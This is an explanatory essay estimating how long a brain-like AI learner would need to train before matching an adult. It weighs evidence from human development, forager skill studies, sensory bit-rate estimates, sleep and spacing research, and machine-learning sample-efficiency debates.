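# How long would a brain-like AI have to learn before it matched an adult?

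## What does it mean to train a brain-like learner, and why does the duration matter?

A brain-like learner is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that learns and thinks by the same principles as the human brain, whatever hardware it runs on. It would presumably start out about as ignorant as a newborn and have to learn for some time before it matched a competent adult. Humans take about two decades to do this, living in a body and among other people, and each year's learning builds on the last. Estimates for a machine range from a couple of weeks to the same two decades, a factor of about 500. Because nobody has built such a learner, people making these estimates have to draw on human development, existing machine learning systems, and calculation.

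### A learner that starts with nothing useful

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gave the idea much of its current shape. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), the first post of a long series, he describes code that could do the intelligent things humans do "for the same underlying reasons". The code would resemble the brain in its algorithm, but it would not be a copy of a particular person's brain (whole brain emulation), and Byrnes does not require artificial neurons that fire in spikes. He also expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can. He considers the cerebellum optional because some people born without one live independently and hold down jobs.

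Engineers would write the learning rules, which would then build a large trained model from experience. Even with the algorithm finished, the system would therefore still have a lot to learn before it matched an adult. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes defines learning from scratch as starting with outputs that help no more often than chance, until learning within one lifetime makes them useful. His examples include a blank flash drive and a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, start at random values. This is a narrower claim than the old "blank slate", because only the content starts out empty, while the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning rates are all innate.

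Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume works this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) covers the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem. Its contents are innate, and some produce behaviour without learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, connected directly to another that makes them run. The Steering Subsystem also supplies drives, through reward signals that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar algorithms, but the squirrel is rewarded for burying nuts and the human (he admits he is oversimplifying) for high social status. A brain-like learner would need both subsystems. Byrnes guesses that a minimal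 Steering Subsystem might contain little more than curiosity and an attraction to human speech and activity, at least early on, when the learner doesn't yet know what is worth attending to.

Byrnes is quite confident of this hypothesis, mostly because it has let him explain many facts about brains and behaviour without hitting a dead end. As more direct evidence, he cites researchers who find that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over only gradually during the first year and beyond. Such experiments are hard to interpret, though, because even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells. A genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each one's connections, so the fine wiring is probably random, and whatever receives the cerebellum's output has to learn to use it. Evolutionary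 psychologists such as Steven Pinker would reject the hypothesis because they think the cortex comes with innate modules, as would anyone who describes evolution as a kind of pretraining. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". If a newborn's cortex already holds useful content, twenty years understates how much learning a machine that starts with random contents would need.

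Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also start from random weights. Unlike a brain-like learner, an LLM then learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of existing writing, before developers adjust it with further training. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes attributes the power of LLMs almost entirely to this imitation of human text. He expects a brain-like learner to develop its abilities on its own, more like AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. For example, children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language will invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He thinks an LLM could not do this from training data that contains no grammar.

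Thousands of chips can speed up an LLM's first stage of training by working on different pages of text at once, because the text exists before training begins and nothing the model does changes it. A child's learning can't be split up this way, because the child's next experience depends on what the child has just done.

A brain-like learner's training would also have no obvious end. Brains keep learning throughout life, and each new lesson builds on stored ones. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) contrasts this with the usual assumption in machine learning of a fixed dataset. LLMs are still bad at lifelong learning. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), attempts to add continual learning to them degrade what the initial training had achieved. "Training time" for a brain-like learner therefore has to mean the time until it reaches adult competence, although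 it would keep learning after that.

### Ten books, one reader or ten

Arguments about how long a brain-like AI would have to learn often confuse three quantities that can differ enormously. Total experience is the combined experience of all copies of the learner. Serial experience is the part that one learner must go through in order, because later learning depends on earlier learning. Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock outside the system. Suppose there are ten books, and each takes ten hours to read.

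| Arrangement | Total reading | Most reading by any one person | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, all ten books | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Ten readers, one book each | 100 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One reader living ten times as fast | 100 hours | 100 hours | 10 hours |

Ten readers can divide up guides to ten unrelated cities, provided they can merge what they know afterwards. But if the books are ten volumes of a mathematics course, the person given volume seven learns almost nothing. The hundred hours of reading then have to happen in sequence, so adding readers doesn't help.

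The last row depends on subjective time, which is time as the learner experiences it. The reader in that row experiences ten seconds for every wall-clock second, so she reads every volume in order, without skipping anything, and finishes the same day. A learner's speed-up factor is the number of subjective seconds that one copy of it experiences per wall-clock second.

The relation fits on one line. Let *E* be the total experience required and *S* the serial part, both in subjective years, and let *N* copies run at speed-up factor *f*. Then the wall-clock time *T* obeys

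$$T \ge \frac{\max(S,\ E/N)}{f}$$

This is a lower bound because it assumes the copies can combine their learning without loss. If *E* and *S* are both twenty years, a million copies at ordinary speed still need twenty years, while one copy at a speed-up factor of 100 needs 73 days. If *E* is still twenty years but *S* is only two, ten copies could finish in two years with no speed-up. Most of the disagreement is about how large *S* is and what limits *f*.

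### "Algorithmically incompressible"

The best-known statement of the slow view comes from Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), in which a former zookeeper named Ana spends years raising Jax, a software creature that learns from experience. During an unsuccessful meeting with a company that wants superhuman AI, she concludes that the common sense people get from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to create, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". Gizmodo's *Ted Chiang redefines how everybody will write about artificial intelligence* interprets the passage as a summary of Chiang's own theory. It may be, but the novella can only state the argument, because fictional events aren't evidence for it.

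In information theory, a string of bits is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string itself will print it. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but nearly all strings are incompressible. There are $2^n$ strings of *n* bits but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ can be shortened by more than *c* bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

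This definition does not involve time. An incompressible file takes as long to send as any other file of its size, and a faster line sends it sooner. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the sensory input to a human brain at around 100 million bits per second. Over twenty years of sixteen-hour days, that comes to about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or five petabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry all of it in about five days. A learner might not be able to absorb the data that fast, but incompressibility would not be the reason.

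Ana's conclusion fits better with what the physicist Charles Bennett called logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps an object's shortest program takes to produce it. A random string can't be compressed, but it is shallow because its program just prints it out. A deep object may have a short program that still takes many steps to run. An upbringing could well be deep in this sense, with each stage needing the result of the one before. But a faster machine can complete the same steps in less time. Even if no steps can be skipped, Ana needs something outside the learner that limits their speed to conclude that learning must take twenty years.

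In the novella, the creatures' need for human contact limits how fast they can learn. They spend their first few subjective months in a "hothouse" that runs about a dozen times faster than real time, so this stage takes about a week. The company then slows them to real time because they have to learn language and social life from people, who can't talk a dozen times faster. Ana tells the visitors that a large enough population of the creatures could one day live at hothouse speed without human help, though privately she is far from sure this would produce the genius the visitors want.

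She also grants that once one creature has lived through its years of learning, anyone can copy the result without limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the same point about real systems. Developers could train one AI to the level of a high-school graduate, save it, and send copies to study every subject at once. So even if the first adult took twenty years to train, the next million could follow almost immediately.

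They nevertheless defend a non-fiction version of the slow view. They argue that people learn nearly everything important by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, and that for complex work this takes twenty to thirty years. An AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one after another, improving the recipe each time, would need as long as a human chef, because the oven is no faster. For evidence from machine learning, they compare AlphaZero with the self-driving company Waymo. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, because a move in a computerised game takes almost no time. Waymo had to learn largely from real roads. When they wrote, it had been learning for fourteen years and, in their judgement, had not yet matched human drivers. They accept that some tasks can be done in parallel (a blind search over ingredient ratios can use many ovens at once), and they gave a 40% chance that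 people would find a way round sequential real-world learning in time for transformative AI by 2043. The comparison is good evidence that slow feedback makes learning slow, but weaker evidence of how many tries a brain-like learner would need, because neither system was brain-like.

Byrnes stands at the other end. He expects the trip from random contents to adult human level to take "maybe a couple weeks".

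### What could shorten the wait, and who would notice

Four possible shortcuts lie between these positions. A faster learner would go through the same serial experience at a higher speed-up factor. Simulated worlds would replace the oven, and perhaps the human teacher, with software fast enough for the learner. Parallel copies would divide up the non-serial part of the experience, then combine the results. Pretrained components, whose contents came earlier from another system or source, would let the learner skip some of its early years. The first shortcut needs the second wherever the physical world or a person sets the pace, because a fast learner would otherwise spend most of its time waiting.

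The duration matters outside the laboratory because it limits how long people could watch an immature system before they had to deal with a mature one. If training takes twenty calendar years, the most advanced brain-like learner in existence will have the abilities of a small child for several years, and then those of a schoolchild. Safety researchers and governments can study it during that time, if its owners let them. A design mistake that shows up in adolescence may take a decade to correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that even if the right algorithms and hardware existed by 2043, artificial chemists and lawyers trained the way humans are would not be ready until 2073.

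If a training run took two weeks, one team could train 26 learners in a year, one after another, and a whole run could start and finish between two monthly meetings. Byrnes's forecast of a very sharp transition to superhuman AI depends on training runs being short, but short runs alone would not make it true, because the run that finally worked might come after years of visible, gradually improving failures.

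## Why does a human take about twenty years to become competent?

Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, and a growing person sleeps through roughly 40% of them. A brain-like learner might have to match the experience gained in the waking hours. But a child also grows during those years, and some of what she can do at eighteen but couldn't at eight comes from longer legs and a stronger grip, which software doesn't need. The twenty years therefore have several causes, and almost all the evidence for separating them comes from human development.

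### A hundred thousand waking hours

In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or eleven hours a day. A post on the forum LessWrong extends the count to age twelve and gets about 200 million waking seconds, or 55,000 hours, though Byrnes disputes the post in its comments. At sixteen waking hours a day after that, the total reaches a little over 100,000 hours by age twenty.

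Words are harder to count. The same post puts a twelve-year-old's total at about 100 million, a figure from a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. That figure is generously rounded. Recordings of children under four suggest they hear a few million adult words a year, and at that rate a twelve-year-old would have heard only tens of millions. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh assumes a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million by adulthood. Applying his rate to the waking hours gives the following totals.

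| Age | Hours awake | Words heard or read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,000 | 32 million |
| 12 | 55,000 | 110 million |
| 20 | 102,000 | 200 million |

Given the recordings, the first row is probably too high, but all of these numbers are tiny compared with the tens of trillions of text fragments that a leading language model trains on.

Researchers have counted practice unusually well for one skill, walking. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), by the psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues, measured how much infants aged 12 to 19 months walked and fell during free play. They averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. According to the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*, the researchers filmed more than 130 infants in a specially designed playroom and another 15 at home. The newspaper also gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, exactly six times the hourly figures and so presumably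 based on six hours on the move. At that rate, an infant takes about two and a half million steps and falls some 18,000 times in six months.

New walkers in the study already covered more ground than expert crawlers and fell about as often, so they lost little by switching. They then improved quickly, in short bouts along irregular paths. But the infants took all those steps because they like moving about, and nobody has tested how few steps, or how few of the 200 million words, would have been enough. These counts measure how much experience people get, which may be much more than they need.

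### How many bits is a childhood?

Estimates of the same experience in bits vary enormously depending on where between the eye and the hand one measures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 100 million bits per second gives about five petabytes over twenty years, but measuring at a different point can give a total sixteen times larger or ten million times smaller. The totals below assume 370 million waking seconds.

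| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 74 petabytes |
| Optic nerve of one eye, upper limit | 100 million | 4.6 petabytes |
| Output of both retinas, natural scenes | 12 million | 550 terabytes |
| Behaviour | 10 | 0.5 gigabytes |

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) explains most of this spread. Each eye has six million cones, the cells that detect colour and detail, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second. Neighbouring cones receive much the same light, so the retina compresses their signals before sending them along the million fibres of the optic nerve. If a strong stimulus makes every fibre fire 50 times a second and each spike carries two bits, the nerve carries 100 million bits per second.

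The eye sends less data when it views ordinary scenes. The LessWrong post uses recordings from guinea-pig retinas, which imply about ten million bits per second for a human eye, and adds only 20% for the second eye because both eyes see nearly the same thing. LeCun assumed ten *bytes* per fibre per second, but the recordings suggest about ten *bits*. Largely for that reason, his method puts a twelve-year-old's total visual input at four petabytes, while the corrected method puts it at 300 terabytes.

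The drop from twelve million bits to ten comes instead from how Zheng and Meister measure information. They count the distinct actions a person could have taken in a given time, including only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) illustrates the rule with typing, where pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key harder, or blinking between keystrokes, does not. An expert typist types ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she produces about ten bits per second.

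People take in information at a similar rate in tasks that involve hardly any movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. The champion at memorising binary digits took in about five bits per second. Zheng and Meister's full list goes up to 30–50 bits per second for recognising objects, so "ten" is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

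If people can take in only ten useful bits per second, a twenty-year-old has learned at most about half a gigabyte. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned at this rate for a hundred years without sleeping would still take in less than four gigabytes. They also consider the objection that experience shapes the brain without passing through attention. For example, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the edges they saw covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180. Learning this restricted range perfectly takes log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits.

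The calculation is right for stripes, but it's a weak basis for a general limit, because the orientation of edges is about the simplest thing a visual system could learn. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for *The New York Times*, found Zheng and Meister's case convincing for conscious tasks. But he objected that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". Half a gigabyte is therefore a reasonable guess at what someone learns by paying attention, but nobody has a good figure for the rest of what they learn.

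Zheng and Meister's other main point, that deliberate thought handles one item at a time, bears more directly on the twenty years. The early stages of vision process the whole scene in parallel, but people at a noisy party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider one line of play before turning to the next. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body, which is only ever in one place, and that abstract thought inherited this limit.

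A person has to learn things one at a time, even when the subjects are unrelated. A girl who learns to swim one summer and to read music the next winter learns them at different times because she has one body and one stream of attention. Some childhood lessons depend on earlier ones, but others come later only because the child was busy learning something else. The length of childhood is therefore an upper limit on the serial experience that a learner as efficient as a human needs, and the real requirement could be much lower.

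### Learning or growing?

In industrial societies, schools and licensing rules set much of the timetable, so the age at which someone qualifies as an electrician is a poor measure of how fast she could have learned the trade. Foraging societies have no such timetable, and anthropologists can weigh the food each person brings home. They have argued for decades about why human childhood is so long. One camp thinks humans need the time to learn difficult ways of getting food. Another thinks children are mostly waiting to grow, and that a long childhood comes with a long life whether or not there is much to learn.

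Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested the learning explanation in 2002 among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania. Humans spend fourteen years or more between weaning and first reproduction, compared with eight for chimpanzees. If humans need the extra years for practice, people who practise less should perform worse. Blurton Jones and Marlowe paid volunteers to dig for tubers, shoot arrows at targets and climb baobab trees. Men and women dug equally well, although they differ greatly in how much they practise digging. Children who had spent years away at boarding school did no worse at digging or archery than children who had never left the bush. Among those willing to climb, climbing didn't improve with age. They found no effect of practice, although they allowed that some skill they hadn't tested might depend on it.

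Learning to find animals is an obvious candidate for what takes so long. In *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006) studied the parts of hunting separately among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. For ten months, an interviewer asked 59 men and boys every other day about their recent hunts. The interviews covered 420 trips and 654 kills, and none of the hunters had been to school.

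Gurven and colleagues conclude from a study of Tsimane hunters that the difficult parts of hunting take another ten to twenty years to learn after a man reaches adult size. A Tsimane man has 90% of his peak strength by 20 and reaches the peak at 29. Hunters came across the most tracks, smells and other signs of animals in their mid-twenties, but they met the most prey at 37, were most likely to kill what they met at 39, and brought home the most calories per hour at about 45. Archery was an exception, since body weight was the only significant predictor of success in contests with a small target 16 metres away. This fits the Hadza result.

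The estimated share of the improvement that comes from skill depends on whether the researchers measured the body by strength or by weight. They compared the predicted performance of a ten-year-old and a forty-year-old, and used age as a proxy for experience after accounting for the body. Experience explained 78% of the rise in encounters with prey when they used strength, but only 17% when they used weight. Weight and age increase together so closely that 59 hunters are too few to separate their effects reliably.

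In a much larger sample, hunters learn earlier. *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) pooled about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. The average hunter peaks at 33, but he already has 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and doesn't drop below that level again until after 56. The average peak age at each site ranges from 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

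"Skill" here still includes strength and stamina, because most of the datasets recorded only the hunters' ages. Well over half the records also come from a single group, the Aché of Paraguay. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli et al., 2022) adds that only 7% of the observations in this sample came from people under 20, and 0.2% from children under ten. The curve for adults is therefore much more trustworthy than the part that would show how children learn.

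Pretelli's team filled some of that gap with published data on 714 children and adolescents in 28 societies, according to Popular Science's *Our long childhoods could be linked to food-gathering skills*. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* (Hagen, 2026) reviews this and other recent work. By adolescence, children gather fruit and shellfish as productively as adults, but they take longer to reach adult levels with tubers and game. Hadza children often collect more calories in a day's foraging than an adult needs. The Tsimane have most of their skills by 20, but the ratings that they and their neighbours give their ability to produce food keep rising into their forties.

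An earlier review, *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, answers "Yes and no" to the question of whether hunting and gathering takes twenty years to learn. By the end of late childhood, children can make simple tools, hunt small animals and choose sensibly what to gather. The last skills they learn, often as adults, are hunting big game and making complicated tools. Basic competence at foraging therefore takes less than twenty years, while mastery takes more. Matching "an adult" could reasonably mean reaching either level, and the time a brain-like AI would need might differ by a factor of three.

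The brain's demand for energy may also account for part of the wait. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues combined two kinds of brain scan to estimate how much glucose the brain uses from birth to adulthood. This use peaks in childhood, when it equals 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its total daily energy requirement. From infancy to puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain uses more glucose. Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) puts the peak at age five, when, in Kuzawa's words, body growth "grinds nearly to a halt".

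The glucose data came from only 36 people, according to the news agency Kazinform, and two curves that mirror each other don't prove that one causes the other. But if Kuzawa is right, children stay small for so long partly because their brains use the energy that their bodies would need to grow faster. Some of that energy goes into building the brain. According to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, the density of synapses, the connections between neurons, peaks at two to three years, the brain reaches roughly adult volume at six, and nerve fibres continue to gain insulation at a high rate until ten. A child therefore has to learn with a brain that is still developing, whereas a machine's hardware would be complete on its first day and wouldn't have to share its energy with a growing body.

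### Experience that comes late, or never

The order and timing of experience matter as well as the amount. A sensitive period is a stage of development in which some experience has a much larger effect than it would later, so a year of the right input then may have more effect than ten years of it afterwards. The clearest human cases are people born with dense cataracts who had surgery long after infancy. Many of them live in India, where one programme alone has given sight to more than 500 blind children since 2005, according to *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery*.

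Some of their visual system works normally from the start. In the University of Hamburg's *Can People Born Blind Learn to See?*, the neuropsychologist Brigitte Röder explains that signals reach the first visual area of the cortex as quickly as in sighted people, whatever the patient's age at surgery. The later stages of processing remain impaired. In *Impaired rapid neural face categorization after reversing long-lasting congenital blindness*, Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025) showed patients six pictures a second, with a face as every fifth picture. A brain that tells faces from other objects should respond each time a face appears, which is 1.2 times a second. The patients' brains did, but more weakly and later than those of sighted people of the same age.

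Anatomy also recovers only partly. Hölig, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Sight restoration in congenitally blind humans does not restore visual brain structure*, found that even years after surgery, patients' visual cortex was thicker than normal and had a smaller surface, much like that of people who are still blind. But Hassett, Hölig and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals born with congenital cataracts exhibit both persisting impairment and extensive recovery*, report widespread recovery in the main bundles of nerve fibres that serve vision. LVPEI's *Active vision after reversing congenital blindness* describes how patients' eye movements also improve, to a degree that surprised Röder, and how those who look around most like sighted people recognise objects best. A late start therefore does lasting damage to some visual skills and much less to others.

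People can apparently become competent without vision. Byrnes guesses that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual (he says he hasn't checked), yet he notes that people who are blind from birth, or deafblind, are "basically just as smart and competent", except where a task needs the missing sense. Dwarkesh similarly argues that the billions of sensory fragments a child receives can't be what makes humans intelligent. Neither offers data, but the careers of blind lawyers and scientists are hard to reconcile with the idea that an adult mind requires petabytes of video. Touch and speech apparently carry much less data than vision, but a blind child still uses them to learn where things are and what people want.

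Helen Keller, who was deafblind, graduated from college at 24, which shows how little sensory input a person can manage with. But she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she needed a great deal of individual attention. From the age of six, she had a teacher who spelled words into her hand all day.

Language seems much harder to do without than sight. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, and some of these children reach adolescence without becoming fluent in any language. In *Maturational Constraints on Language Learning* (1990), the psychologist Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language every day for at least 30 years. Some had signed from birth, some had started at school between four and six, and some had started after twelve. All three groups handled basic word order well. On the finer grammar inside signs, those who had signed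 from birth did best and those who had started after twelve did worst, despite their decades of practice.

The late starters struggled partly because they had learned little language of any kind when they were small. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) compared deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language at school. Those who had spoken a language before losing their hearing understood complex signed sentences far better than those who had had little early language. Early speech had prepared them to learn sign language, which is good evidence of truly serial learning, where later learning depends on earlier learning.

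It also weakens one of Dwarkesh's arguments. He says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still become fully intelligent. But a deaf child in a signing family sees language all day, so her total may not be low, and deaf children who do get too little language early on often have difficulties later.

A machine might have sensitive periods too. If they exist only because ageing brain tissue becomes less changeable, engineers could prevent them by keeping the machine's plasticity switched on, or by restoring it. But some evidence from machine learning suggests that ageing tissue isn't the whole explanation. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained an artificial neural network to classify pictures, which they blurred at first, as a cataract would. The network caught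 up if they removed the blur early, but if they removed it later, it never fully recovered, however long it trained on sharp pictures.

An artificial network has no tissue to age, so the effect must have come from the learning process, in which early training affects what later training can change. A brain-like AI might well have the same weakness, although a small image classifier is very different from a brain. If so, the AI would need the right experience in the right order, and engineers who got the order wrong might have to restart training from an earlier saved copy.

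### Nights, and days between lessons

A person sleeps for about 73,000 of the 175,000 hours in her first twenty years. A machine that needed no sleep could go through the same waking experience in about twelve years at human speed. Whether it could do without sleep depends on what sleep is for.

Some sleep is for learning. Robert Stickgold, LaTanya James and Allan Hobson, in *Visual discrimination learning requires sleep after training* (2000), trained people to pick out a pattern in a briefly flashed image. People normally get better at this over the next few days without further practice. Those who stayed awake on the first night showed no significant improvement, even after two full nights of recovery sleep. Apparently, they needed to sleep on the night after training to benefit from it.

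An artificial network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it already knows, but it retains both if it trains on a mix of new and old examples. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that the hippocampus stores each day's events quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so has time to fit them in among older memories. Recordings from rats support their proposal, since cells that fire together as a rat runs through a place tend to fire together again when it sleeps.

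If this is right, replay is part of the learning algorithm, and a brain-like learner would need something equivalent, but it might not need eight hours a night. Replay in sleeping rats runs several times faster than the original events, and nobody knows how much of the night it takes up in humans. Even jellyfish, which have no brain, have a sleep-like state, so sleep probably also does maintenance that a computer could skip. People also replay events while awake, and Byrnes notes that someone going over yesterday in his head isn't paying attention to what is in front of him. The 100,000 waking hours therefore include a good deal of time when people take in little new experience.

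The other delay comes from spacing, because people remember material longer if they spread their study over several sessions than if they cram the same number of minutes into one. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Nicholas Cepeda, Edward Vul and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,350 people, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. The best gap was about 20–40% of a week for a test one week after the review, and about 5–10% of a year for a test one year after it.

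At least some of the benefit of spaced learning comes from chemistry. Enikö Kramár, Alex Babayan and colleagues, in *Synaptic evidence for the efficacy of spaced learning* (2012), stimulated slices of rat hippocampus with bursts of electricity that strengthen synapses. A second round 10 or 30 minutes later added nothing, but one an hour later more than doubled the effect. Synapses that missed the first round seem to need that hour before they can respond to the second. A machine would have no reason to copy this delay unless it turned out to help the learning itself.

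Chemical processes that last an hour can't easily explain why the best gap between study sessions is several weeks when the test is far off, or why it changes with the date of the test. Those longer gaps look more like a property of the learning algorithm. For example, a review may do more good once the learner has partly forgotten the material and has to work to recall it. In that case the best gap should depend on how much the learner experiences between sessions, so a learner running a hundred times faster than a person could fit a week's gap into less than two hours. It could also study other subjects during the gap, as a schoolgirl who revises her French every Friday does arithmetic on the other days. Spacing therefore makes each subject take longer without adding much to the total length of schooling.

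## Would a brain-like algorithm need as little experience as a human?

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. People seem to be far more sample-efficient than current AI systems, and Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to match people because it would learn the way they do. But nobody knows how much of human efficiency comes from the brain's learning algorithm and how much from things that engineers might leave out or get wrong, such as innate drives or the brain's hundred trillion synapses.

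Two essays from June 2026 disagree about how much there is to explain. Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in 200 million words while growing up, whereas developers train the leading LLMs on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (word fragments). He calls the difference "close to a million fold", which is the top of the range. Ten trillion tokens would make it 50,000-fold, and the 15 to 40 trillion used for the largest open models would make it 75,000- to 200,000-fold. All of these differences are enormous, and Dwarkesh concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

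In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche says he thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. He attributes the gap mainly to what people already know, the size of their brains and their ability to practise in imagination. He expects developers to close much of the rest with familiar methods, usually by using more computation on each piece of data.

Byrnes replied in the comments that the comparison is subtle but that he still thinks the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing deep learning. He concedes that the view of the brain as just a gigantic LLM is coherent, but he doesn't believe it, because brains keep learning, plan with a model of the world and never learn by pure imitation, and because the cortex's circuits look nothing like an LLM's layers. If Byrnes is right, copying the brain's algorithm would reproduce most of its sample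 efficiency, but if Knoche is right, the copy would also need a great deal of capacity and computation.

### Thirty hours behind the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive in about thirty hours (Dwarkesh says twenty). Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles while supervising its software as it steered. The table converts these distances to hours, assuming 25 miles per hour, and takes the teenager's waking hours from the earlier count.

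| Experience | Hours | Compared with the lessons | Compared with sixteen waking years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving lessons | 30 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Waking life to age sixteen | 78,000 | 2,600 | 1 |
| Waymo's fleet | 8 million | 270,000 | 100 |
| Tesla's fleet | 400 million | 13 million | 5,000 |

Comparing a fleet's mileage with a teenager's driving lessons alone is unfair, because the teenager already knows what a pedestrian is and roughly what one will do next. Dwarkesh allows for this and still finds a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude. Tesla's mileage fits that estimate, but Waymo's fits only if one adds the billions of miles its software has driven in simulation. The companies also don't learn from every mile, and they want a better driver than a sixteen-year-old with thirty hours' practice, who is not safe by most standards.

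Knoche thinks the size of the car's computer matters most. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) at four bits each. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses, and small networks generally need more data than large ones to perform equally well. He guesses there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, with more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has run the experiment. Even driving around the clock, it would get 17,500 hours of experience, less than a quarter of the teenager's waking life.

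Byrnes agrees that the usual comparison is unfair. His point was that no known general-purpose learning algorithm could learn to drive from thirty hours in a real car, even after eighteen years' worth of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he argues, somebody would have done it already, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche accepts that some ideas are still missing, but he does not accept that this approach would have been easier, partly because the finished network might not fit in a car.

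Byrnes's thought experiment is the right comparison for a brain-like learner because it gives both learners the same amount of experience. But his only evidence is that no company has succeeded this way, and companies with billions of miles of data have had little reason to try.

### What a player already knows

Video games offer a cleaner way to measure the value of prior knowledge, because researchers can change a game so that this knowledge helps less. Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). People who see a platform game for the first time assume that ladders are for climbing, that spikes hurt and that a key opens a door. The researchers made versions that hid such cues. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Another made things that behaved alike look different, and a third rotated the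 whole game so that gravity pulled sideways.

Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main object cues at once, the time players took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising which moves had killed them. The researchers also tested a curiosity-driven AI agent on a smaller game. Losing most of these cues hardly affected the agent because it had never used them.

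Familiar cues therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game. Prior knowledge as a whole probably makes a larger difference, since even the masked players knew that objects persist and that pressing a key makes something move.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), by Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, describes a program called EMPA that starts out with general notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It works out the rules of each new game, writes them as a small simulation and plans with it. On 90 games in the style of old Atari titles, EMPA learned about as quickly as people did, often within minutes. So a machine with good enough prior knowledge doesn't need some undiscovered learning rule to match people at simple games. But EMPA got its knowledge from its programmers, and it isn't a deep learning system, so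 we can learn little from it about how a neural network could acquire such knowledge for itself.

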